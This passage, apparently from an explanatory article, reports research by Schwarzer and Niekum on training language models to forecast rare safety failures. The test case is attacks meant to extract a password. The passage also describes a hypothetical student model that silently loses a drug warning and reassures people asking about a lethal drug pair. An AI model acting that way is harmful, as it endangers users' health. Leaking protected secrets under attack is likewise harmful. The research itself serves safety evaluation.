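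They then fine-tuned models to make such forecasts more accurate. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this cut the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold, while ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut it less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training reduced the risk of revealing the password by about the same amount. The first version of the method often made models more predictable by making them less safe, so Schwarzer and Niekum had to block updates that would increase the risk on any prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but the improvement was smaller.

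The training data for this method included examples of the rare attacks, so the method can't forecast a type of failure that nobody has thought of. The loss of a single drug warning may be such a failure. If the student answered every other question about drugs well, its highest risk scores on an ordinary test would come from unrelated questions. Extending a line through those scores wouldn't reveal that the student reassures people who ask about the lethal pair.
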